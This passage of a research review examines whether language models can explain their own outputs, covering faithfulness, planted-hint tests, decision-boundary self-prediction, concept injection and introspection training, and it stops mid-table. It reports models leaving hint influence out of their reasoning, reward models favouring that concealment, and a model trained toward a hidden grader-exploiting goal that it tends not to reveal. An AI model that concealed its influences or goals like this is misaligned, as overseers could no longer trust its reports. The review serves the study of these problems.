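# Can Language Models Be Trusted to Interpret Themselves? The Limits of Self-Explanation and the Cost of Checking It

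## What does it mean for a language model to explain itself?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and users often ask them to explain what they have just written. A self-explanation is any account a model gives of its own answers, its internal numbers, or habits it picked up in training. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, have begun to use self-explanations as evidence and to train models to write better ones. They do this largely because the inside of a model is hard to understand by other means.

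### Weights, activations and features

A simple addition problem illustrates the difficulty. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, for 36 + 59 in a single word, and it answered 95.

The model produces that answer using a set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns input into output. A large model can have billions or even trillions of weights, and nobody chose their values. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how training sets them. Developers start with random values and have the model guess the next word in a vast body of text, trillions of times. After each guess, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. The weights stay the same after training, and the model uses the same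 ones for arithmetic and for sonnets.

Activations change from text to text. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to those numbers. An activation is the list at one layer and one position in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the sum of the token's starting list and everything the layers so far have added. Some additions come from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the rest come from blocks that process the information already at a position. When Haiku was ready to answer, the activation at the last position contained information from "36" and "59".

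Anyone with the files can print all these numbers without understanding what the model is doing. A single number in an activation usually contributes to several unrelated computations, so researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of possible activations that represent a recognisable property of the text or task. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used two paths of features to compute the sum. One path estimated the sum at about 92. The other handled only the last digits, through a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths produced the answer, 95.

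By Barez and colleagues' definition, a feature must also affect what the model does. The last-digit feature meets this requirement. It was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year, 1995, equals 1959 plus 36. When the researchers swapped it for the feature that combines two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998. This account is still a reconstruction, because Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation in a more readable replacement network that imitates the model imperfectly. They report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

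The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach that method, but the researchers had found no sign of it inside the model.

### Four things that go by one name

Haiku's reply is the most familiar kind of self-explanation, an answer to "why did you say that?". To write it, the model can draw on the conversation so far, including its own "95", and on what it learned in training about how people explain sums. Its weights process the text but are not part of it, so the model cannot look them up during a conversation, just as a person cannot inspect the wiring of their own brain.

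It is less clear whether the model has anything further to go on. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, adopt Sarkar's argument that it does not: the model generates the explanation by the same prediction process as the answer, and this process carries no information about itself. That is probably a little too strong. Attention can reach back to activations at earlier positions, including some that helped produce "95", so traces of the original computation are available. But ordinary training does little to make a model use them. Lindsey and colleagues observe that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a different process. Its explanation therefore need not match how it adds.

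A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, it can be part of the computation it describes, because each sentence becomes input for the next. If Haiku had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, it could have used the carried 1 from that text, and the explanation that misdescribed its one-word answer might have been true. But a chain of thought isn't guaranteed to show how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes Claude receiving a hint about the answer to a hard problem and working backwards to find steps that would lead to it.

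Researchers can also bypass the conversation by copying an activation out of the target, the model they want to understand, feeding it into a copy of the same model in place of a word, and asking for a description. This copy, called the explainer, receives only the activation, a list of numbers, and not the text it came from. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a trained version of the technique. When Claude was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the description of its activation already mentioned the planned rhyme, "rabbit". Another description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* reports that the untrained technique also sometimes produces explanations that sound sensible but are entirely made up.

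In the remaining kind of self-explanation, a copy of the model receives the weights as files, along with tools for running experiments, and studies them as a human scientist would. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines an agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that designs and runs its own experiments on the components of a network. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), agents propose competing hypotheses about what a feature stands for and test them against one another.

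A model can read the weights of a small enough network as text. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network, with no tools, and the model correctly named the game, Breakout. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the core of that study with Claude Opus 5.5 and found that printing a network of 13,586 weights takes roughly 36,000 to 63,000 tokens, depending on the number format. At the lower rate, about 2.6 tokens per weight, a model with a billion weights would take 2.6 billion tokens to print. A large model therefore cannot read all its own weights as text and has to load parts of itself as files and compute on them.

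What such a researcher finds depends heavily on the information and tools it has. Takehi's group asked Astra which of two small language models had been trained to flatter its users. Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights, but got all three pairs right once it could inspect attention patterns on its own prompts. In Kundu's version, Claude succeeded in all six runs using the weights and the model's vocabulary. But when Kundu asked Claude what language three other networks had learned from, it fell back on what is usually true and answered "English" in all 15 runs, although two of the three had learned from Python code and romanised Japanese. Memory can mislead a model in a similar way. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* found evidence that Opus 4.1 had memorised the published analysis of at least one task it was supposed to investigate.

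In both weight-reading studies, the subjects were other, much smaller networks. A model that applied the same methods to its own weights would get the same evidence as any equally skilled outsider. The result would count as self-explanation only because the model giving the explanation and the model being explained have the same weights.

### Faithful, plausible, and privileged

The standard vocabulary for judging explanations comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it matches the process that produced the behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against conflating the two, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when it has legal consequences.

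Haiku's account of its sum is very plausible but mostly unfaithful. The model did combine a 6 with a 9 to get the final digit, but nothing inside it corresponds to the carrying it described. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Faithfulness also doesn't depend on getting the answer right. A model that names the wrong illness because the user suggested it, and admits this, has explained itself faithfully.

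An unfaithful account can still predict behaviour very well. Anyone who believed that Haiku carries the 1 would expect it to answer 95, and to give the correct total for every other pair of numbers. Those predictions hold as long as the model adds correctly. Even a mistake might not show that the account is false, since 85 could come from a forgotten carry or from a rough estimate ten too low. But outside such sums, Lindsey and colleagues saw the last-digit feature at work in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, which nobody would have reason to expect from the schoolbook account.

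The carrying story is probably a confabulation, a false but plausible claim that stands in for a real cause or content the speaker cannot access. The white jacket is another example. Confabulating differs from lying because a liar has access to the truth and withholds it.

Philosophers of mind use the term privileged access for what someone can know about themselves in a way that others can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without observing their own behaviour. For a language model, the term means an advantage in explaining itself over another model that has the same data and training. The comparison matters because a correct self-report may rest on clues available to everyone. For example, after writing a sentence, a model can sometimes use clues in the text to name its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls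 how random its choice of words is. But Barez and colleagues cite work by Song and others in which models judged their own temperature no better than they judged that of other models.

In Binder and colleagues' *Looking Inward*, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Barez and colleagues conclude from the evidence so far that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that a model reads its own activations more easily simply because it already works in that format, while an outsider has to learn to translate them, and that this advantage is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. That seems right about psychology, but the advantage is still just as useful to someone who wants an accurate description of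 the model.

Belinda Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, builds the comparison into a definition. Introspective interpretability, in Li's sense, covers methods that make a model's statements about itself faithfully reflect its internals and behaviour. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, is one attempt at it. A model counts as introspective if it shows "privileged, causal self-consistency", and Li unpacks the phrase with a model that makes medical diagnoses:

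- Self-consistency means that the description is accurate. If the model tends to adopt whatever illness the user suggests, it should report that the suggestion is influencing it.
- Causality means that description and behaviour move together. If further training cures the habit, the report should change. In the other direction, training the model to state that it ignores users' suggestions should make it ignore them. Li concedes that nobody may be able to enforce this for every kind of training.
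- Privileged access means that the model outdoes a second model with equal resources and full access to the first one's inputs and outputs. Otherwise the second could run the first many times, watch what it does, and explain it just as well.

Haiku's account of its sum would pass the accuracy test as a description of behaviour but not as a description of mechanism. Li's definition allows either kind of description, so a claim that a model "can introspect" means little until its author specifies which kind they mean.

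### Why ask the model, and why doubt it

By Anthropic's estimate, a person needs a few hours to understand the traced circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, while asking the model takes seconds. The model answers in plain language, so a doctor or a lawyer can ask follow-up questions without learning any tools. *Using an LLM to explain itself, and the limitations of such methods* (Africa, 2026) adds that a model can describe concepts nobody thought to list in advance, and that its explanations should in theory improve as models become more capable. Most other ways of studying a model get harder as it grows. However, self-explanation is this quick and easy mainly in conversation. Anthropic's activation-reading method writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to use on every token of a long transcript, and checking an explanation takes extra work whatever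 its source.

The worry about self-explanation is that the model being examined also writes the report. Africa notes that the explainer and the target share training data and internal representations, so the audit is not structurally independent of the model it audits. Training the explainer does not obviously help, since the training signal may select for something other than accuracy. Using a copy of the model as a researcher has the same problem, because the copy is likely to share any blind spot in the target.

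This unease includes three separate doubts, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. The first is that a model may be unable to explain itself. Haiku's arithmetic seems to be an example, and greater honesty would not have corrected its explanation.

A model may also leave out of its answers something it could report. Anthropic describes a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to get high scores from the automated graders used in training by exploiting their biases. When asked directly, the model tended not to reveal the goal, although the researchers could find features for it inside the model. A greater ability to introspect would not fix this, and might make the model better at concealing the goal.

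Readers may be unable to tell whether a model's stated reasons are its actual ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found a model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong. Expertise helps to some extent. A doctor may spot flawed reasoning in a diagnosis that a lay reader finds convincing because of its technical terms. But medical knowledge can't show the doctor whether the model used that reasoning to reach the diagnosis.

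## Does a model know why it answered as it did?

Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method, in which the tens can't be completed until the 1 is carried. Inside the model, two paths ran in parallel, and neither depended on a carried digit. One path estimated the sum, using a feature for adding something near 57 that fed a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other got the last digit from a memorised table. Anthropic's researchers first traced these paths on the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=", then found the same features when they traced the "95" in the conversation where the model described its method.

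Models sometimes describe their work correctly. When Anthropic traced Claude finding the square root of 0.64, the steps Claude wrote matched features inside the model for the square root of 64. When the task was the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one, even though the written working looked as ordinary as it had for the square root.

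### An argument that no model can explain itself

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, gives an argument on which Haiku could not have done any better. It has four steps:

1. A real explanation of how a system produced an output has to draw on facts about that process, such as the training data, weights or activations involved.
2. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model simply runs again, predicting one token after another as it did before.
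3. The facts about how the first output came about are not available to this second run.
4. The explanation therefore cannot reflect those facts, however much it sounds as if it does.

Sarkar argues that asking for an answer and an explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but the explanation still has no connection to the mechanism that produced it. He calls such explanations "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they seem to describe, and suggests that chatbots should tell users this when they offer one. Exoplanations can still help a user think critically about an answer, but treating them as evidence is dangerous. For example, the New York lawyers who filed a brief full of invented cases had tried to check them by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it said they were.

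The argument depends mostly on its third step, a claim about what information reaches the second run, which experiments can test. The claim could be wrong in two ways. A model may be able to use traces of the first computation that attention can still reach. Or training may give a model accurate information about its own habits, which it can report without drawing on any particular computation. There is evidence for both, though it is not strong.

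### Planted hints

For most answers, nobody has traced the circuit that produced them to compare it with the model's explanation. Researchers instead add a known influence and check whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They added biasing cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models followed these cues without mentioning them in the chain of thought.

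In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, and asked each one with and without a cue. One question was which culture was known as the temple-mound builders. The model normally chose the correct answer, Mississippian. The researchers then added that a Stanford professor thought the answer was Hohokam. If the model switched to Hohokam, a second model read its chain of thought and judged whether it described the professor's influence. Repeating the professor's opinion was not enough to pass.

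DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that its developers trained it to work through problems at length in writing before answering. It described the professor's influence in 59% of the cases where it switched. The ordinary DeepSeek model built on the same base did so in 7%. Chua and Evans found the same gap in two other model families, but the rates depended heavily on the cue:

| Planted cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
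|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square next to one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| A wrong answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

The last row is closest to everyday use. When a user pushes back and the model changes its answer, the model almost never attributes the change to the pushback in its reasoning.

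Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when the hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long explanation is no more trustworthy than a short one. When reinforcement learning (training by reward) led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

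Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, on 498 questions. When a hint influenced an answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted a model's rate better than size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which suggest an answer the user would like. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

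These percentages are less reliable than they look. Young applied three ways of classifying responses to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Chua and Evans found that their cues changed 10% to 30% of models' answers, but that models also change 1% to 5% of their answers for no particular reason, so some of the "unfaithful" switches may have had nothing to do with the cue.

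It is also unclear what we can infer about self-knowledge from a pass or a failure. The hint is in the prompt, so a model can mention it without introspecting. A model that leaves it out may be unable to tell that the hint mattered, or may just not have written it down. Young found that keywords for the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, and concludes that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. That may be so, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, and a model can mention a hint without recognising its effect.

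Training may well discourage such mentions. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o act as a reward model, an automated grader that scores responses during training, and it preferred the responses that hid the cue's influence. A grader that sees only one response has no way to detect that the model switched its answer, and a confident argument for Hohokam reads better than a long, hesitant response that finally defers to a professor. DeepSeek-R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers and ignored the reasoning, which could explain why it did better. This evidence is indirect because Chua and Evans had no access to the developers' actual graders.

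### Asking what would have changed the answer

A model can pass a hint test by reading its prompt, but it can't pass the next test that way. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked models what change to the input would have changed their answer. Suppose a model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have made it say low risk, and it answers that a pressure of 110 would have. Anyone can check this by entering 110 in a new conversation.

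The researchers also wanted to know whether the change was the smallest that would work. They simplified three prediction tasks (income, house prices and heart disease) until each had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, and had seven models predict the outcome for every input. This gave them each model's complete decision boundary, the line between inputs that get one answer and inputs that get the other. Then, for each input, they asked the model for a change that would flip its prediction and tested the changed input in a fresh conversation.

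With no further instructions, the models nearly always gave a change that worked, but it was usually far bigger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three tasks, but on house prices it overshot the boundary by an average of 42% of the full range of the data. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it named the largest house available, which had four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. This answer is true but tells the user very little about how small a change would have been enough.

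When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would flip the prediction, the models often made changes that were too small. On the income task, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the models found the smallest working change 14.9% of the time, and no model got above 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues found that an unstable decision boundary could not explain most of these failures. When they reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed changes failed under every wording. Trying 20 versions of the request for an explanation also made little difference. In a summary also titled *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne adds that the models did not seem to try to predict their own decisions when reasoning, and that telling them to do so barely helped. More capable models did hardly any better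 than weaker ones. Mayne's explanation is that training rewards models for predicting the world and almost never for predicting their own decisions.

This failure is in one way worse than Haiku's. Haiku's account of how it did its sum was false, but it would have predicted Haiku's answers. The models in this study did not need to describe a mechanism, and their accounts still failed to predict what they would do. A doctor who relied on one of these accounts might prescribe a drug to lower a patient's blood pressure slightly, then find that the model's assessment had not changed.

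### Preferences that a model can report

Models do better when asked about a lasting preference. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a large set of arbitrary preferences and then asked the models what those preferences were.

They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options in each case differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For every attribute the researchers drew a random number between −100 and +100 to say how much the character cared about it. These preference weights have nothing to do with the weights of the network. A character's score for an option was the sum

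w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅,

where each *w* is a preference weight and each *a* is the option's value on that attribute, put on a common scale. The character chose the option with the higher score. Because the numbers were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers trained both models on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, without showing them the preference weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models were using. These estimates closely matched the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

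The preference weights that the models reported correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not been trained on the choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. The models also couldn't have inferred their preferences from their own choices, because they never chose and reported in the same conversation. The information must have been stored in the network during training.

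This is a problem for Sarkar's argument, at least in its strongest form. A model can apparently say something true about why it chooses as it does, even though nobody told it and nothing in the conversation gives it away. But the result is modest. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the real preference weights. For comparison, the highest figure Plunkett and colleagues know of for people describing their own choices is about 0.80. (Further training made the models' reports considerably more accurate.)

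Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose low ceilings may also have taught the models to say that they like low ceilings, without introspecting when they report it. The study doesn't establish privileged access either, since an outsider with the same 5,000 choices could run the same kind of regression and probably describe the models' preferences more accurately than the models do.

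The result is also compatible with the failures on decision boundaries. A model might be able to report roughly which factors affect its answer, and in which direction, but not the exact point at which the answer would change. A rough report could be useful to someone checking whether a patient's age counts against them in the model's answers, but it would not be enough for a doctor choosing a target blood pressure.

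### Putting a concept into the activations

None of these experiments compares a model's report with its activations at the time. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, does so by putting something known into the activations and asking the model whether it notices. Jack Lindsey, the first author of the addition study, calls the method concept injection. It works as follows:

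1. Build a vector for a concept. To get one for "oceans", the researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about oceans" and records the activation just before it replies. Subtracting the average activation for other words leaves a list of numbers that stands for what is particular to oceans.
2. Add the vector to the model's activations at one layer while it processes a different text. If *h* is the ordinary activation, *v* the concept vector and α the strength, the new activation is *h* + α*v*.
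3. Ask the model. The text it is processing explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. Score the reply. It counts as a success only if it is coherent, says yes, names the right concept, and says yes before it names the concept.

The order in the last step matters because adding a vector for oceans makes a model more likely to talk about oceans. That effect alone may explain the answer "I am thinking about oceans". It doesn't explain "yes, I notice something" in the same way, because nothing in the concept of oceans means "yes".

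Lindsey sets out four conditions for what he calls introspective awareness. First, the model's report of its internal state must be accurate. Second, the report must be grounded, which means it would have been different if the state had been different. A model that describes itself as a language model is accurate, but probably only because training taught it to say so. Third, the state must influence the report internally, so a model that works out its obsession with oceans by rereading its own sentences does not count. Fourth, the model must in some way represent the fact that it is in that state, instead of just putting the state into words. Lindsey says the experiments give only indirect evidence for this last condition.

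Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the commercial models claimed to detect one. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

The model usually failed to detect the injection at low strengths, and at high strengths it talked about the injected concept, such as vegetables or dust, instead of answering the question. Sometimes it denied the injection while showing its effects. After an injection of "ocean", one reply reported detecting nothing but included the sentence "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even the successful replies contained details that nobody can check, such as descriptions of how the injected thought felt, and Lindsey suspects that the model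 made many of them up.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on why a model answered as it did. The researcher inserts an out-of-place word, "bread", into the conversation as if the model had said it. When asked about the word, Opus 4.1 normally replies that it was an accident. But if the researcher also injects the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepts the word as intended. The visible text is the same in both cases, so the model's answer must depend on its earlier activations. This is direct evidence against Sarkar's third step, but it also shows that an injected concept can lead the model to claim an intention it never had.

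### Noticing something without knowing what

Lindsey's main results come from Anthropic's models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. In 2026 several groups repeated the experiment on open-weight models, and their results suggest that detecting an injected concept and naming it are separate abilities.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable replies, and Llama in 31.7%. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses did not resemble the right answers, although they should have if the models could partly identify what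 was in their activations.

Two further tests support this. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, so that it was no longer active during the reply, Qwen detected it about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less, especially when the injection was in later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones, in some cases after about 43 words instead of 12. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model registers that something is unusual and then guesses what it was. They attribute correct guesses mostly to the injection, which is still pushing the model to talk about the concept. They compare this to the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people make up much of what they say about the causes of their behaviour.

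Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a model that detects injections but denies it. They used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and injected a concept only while it processed the part of the conversation before the question, so the model had to rely on stored traces of the concept to answer. When they asked whether anyone had injected a concept, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so the replies alone would have suggested that the model noticed nothing.

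The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a model could access its earlier states and described Lindsey's results. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, but by only 0.6 percentage points, to 0.8%, without an injection. They also converted the model's activations at each layer into word probabilities to see what it would have answered at that point. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of the network's 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

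In Llama-3.3-70B, however, the same document cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Even in Qwen, a vaguely worded question preceded by meaningless filler text gave 84% accuracy, more than with the document. So the document can't have worked simply by teaching the model what to look for. A negative result with one prompt is weak evidence of what a model can detect, and a positive result may depend on wording that nobody would have thought of in advance.

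Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found more information about which concept was injected than Lederman and Mahowald's work would suggest. Given a list of nine concepts, their model picked out "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, though it never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection may make certain words more likely, which is not the same as the model recognising what happened. The difference may not matter much to someone who wants to use the model's report, as long as the model produces the right word, but it usually fails to do so when asked an open question.

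*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) proposes a mechanism for how Google's Gemma3-27B notices injected thoughts. In this account, a set of "gate" features makes the model answer "No" by default when asked about them. Hundreds of thousands of weaker features, called evidence carriers, each respond to disturbances in a particular direction. An injection activates many of these carriers, and when together they suppress the gates enough, the model can answer "Yes".

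The team tested this by changing the gates. When they set the top gates back to their undisturbed levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the disturbed levels into a run without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Naming the concept depended on largely different parts of the network, in later layers, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald.

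The ability seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about as often when there was none (42.3%) as when there was one. Post-training also appears to suppress the ability. When the researchers removed the direction in activation space that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. One possible reason is that models learn to deny having any thoughts, which hides a real signal.

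### Is it only noise?

*Introspection or entropy?* suggests a much duller explanation. Disturbing the activations of a model that normally answers "no" with great confidence may make it less confident about everything. Some of its answers will then flip to "yes", whether or not the question is about injected thoughts. Once it has said yes, the injected vector is still there and supplies the right word.

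Lindsey had checked for this by injecting concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer is plainly "no", and found no increase in "yes". The reply is that counting answers can hide the effect. A model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, then converts these scores into probabilities. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the logit for "yes" is 10 below that for "no" on the question "Is the Earth flat?", but only 2 below on the question about injections. If an injection raises the "yes" logit by 5 on both questions, the probability of "yes" goes from about 0.005% to 0.7% on the first and from 12% to 95% on the second, so the more likely answer changes only on the second.

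*Introspection or entropy?* therefore compares the logits directly in 14 open-weight models. On average, injections shifted the logits for the question about injected thoughts no more than those for factual questions (difference 0.013, 95% confidence interval −0.138 to 0.163). A second test asked the model about one concept while injecting another. A model that could read its own state should say yes to "oceans" far more often when the injected concept was oceans than when it was something else. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference.

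The second result is evidence against models being able to read the content of their activations in this way, and it is consistent with how often they answered "apple". It is weaker evidence on whether they notice a disturbance at all, since a model that notices only that something is wrong would also answer yes in both cases. In the first test, the models also varied widely around the average. Qwen-1.7B moved 4.14 more on the question about injections than on factual ones, and Qwen-32B moved 2.83 less.

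Growing uncertainty alone also cannot explain why "yes" becomes much more likely than "no". If an injection only brought the two answers closer to equally likely, "yes" should never get much above 50%. But Macar and colleagues found that Gemma detected an injection of "trees" 97% of the time, and in Pearson-Vogel's model "yes" came close to 100% in the later layers.

But some of the effect is probably a general tendency to answer yes. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen under injection whether it felt as though it had hands, and at one of the settings where detection worked best, it answered yes 29% of the time. It also agreed in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. They therefore rely on the layers where its answers about itself clearly stand out. The effect survives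 at those layers, so it seems fair to conclude that some models can detect, unreliably, that something has disturbed their activations.

Detecting an injected concept is still a long way from knowing why a model gave an answer. An injected vector is an artificial disturbance that would never occur in ordinary use. A bias built in by training is part of the model's normal state, so the model has no undisturbed state to compare it with. A detector for anomalies could miss such a bias completely, even if it caught every injected concept.

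### Reasoning that stays off the page

For now, a model's written reasoning is often a better guide than the account it gives afterwards, even though the reasoning fails to mention many hints. Late in 2026, however, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI both reported that models are doing more unwritten reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it should probably go with the professor's answer, a reader could see the influence. If a model takes that step without writing it down, the reader has to ask about it later, and the model has to answer as Haiku did about its sum. The rise from 7% to 59% in Chua and Evans's test came from models that write out their reasoning at length, so there is little reason to expect the same improvement for steps that a model never writes.

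## Can a model be trained to explain its own computations?

Mayne blamed models' poor grasp of their own decisions on training that almost never rewards them for predicting those decisions. Several groups have tried to add that reward, mostly in the same way. They use an outside method, such as an experiment on the model's activations, to get answers to thousands of questions about the model. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, until it gives those answers itself. They hope it will also answer correctly when nobody has run the experiment.

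### Borrowed labels

Li and colleagues tried this with three types of question about a target:

- **Feature descriptions:** What kind of text activates this feature? If a direction in activation space responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
- **Activation patching:** What would the model say if someone replaced some of its activations? The researchers run the model on "Paris is the capital of", swap in activations from "Rome is the capital of" at one position, and record whether the answer changes from France to Italy.
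- **Input ablation:** What would the model say without part of the prompt? The researchers add a hint such as "The answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, then remove it and compare the answers.

Patching and ablation experiments provide the right answers for their own questions, but no experiment provides the right description of a feature. Li and colleagues used features of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that had been found with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a long list of features. The labels came from a public database, where a language model had written each one based on passages that activated the feature.

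Training then minimises the loss

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(T(M, qᵢ) | qᵢ).

Here M is the target, qᵢ is one of n questions about it, and T is the outside method, so T(M, qᵢ) is the label. The term p(…) is the probability that the explainer assigns to that label given the question. The loss falls as the explainer assigns higher probability to the labels, whether or not T was right.

The researchers ask about a feature by inserting its direction into the question in place of a word. If the explainer's internal format differs from the target's, they also train a mapping alongside the explainer to convert the target's numbers into the explainer's format. Training changes the explainer's weights but not the target's, so the "self-explaining" model is, strictly speaking, a retrained copy that describes the original, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

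After training, the open model Qwen3-8B predicted the exact result of patching its own activations 64% of the time, up from 5%, and the exact result of removing a hint 83% of the time, up from 9%. The untrained model had reported that a hint affected its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the hints did.

### The model itself, or a close relative?

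Li and colleagues' main claim, the privileged access hypothesis, is that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than other models trained on the same task. To test this, they trained several models to explain Llama-3.1-8B's computations, using the same labels for each.

For 1,550 features held out of training, another language model rated how closely each description matched the feature's label. Full activations mix many features and have no labels, so a simulator model used the description to predict which words in a text the activation would respond to. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses, multiplied by 100.

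| Explainer | Similarity of its activations to the target's | Held-out features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
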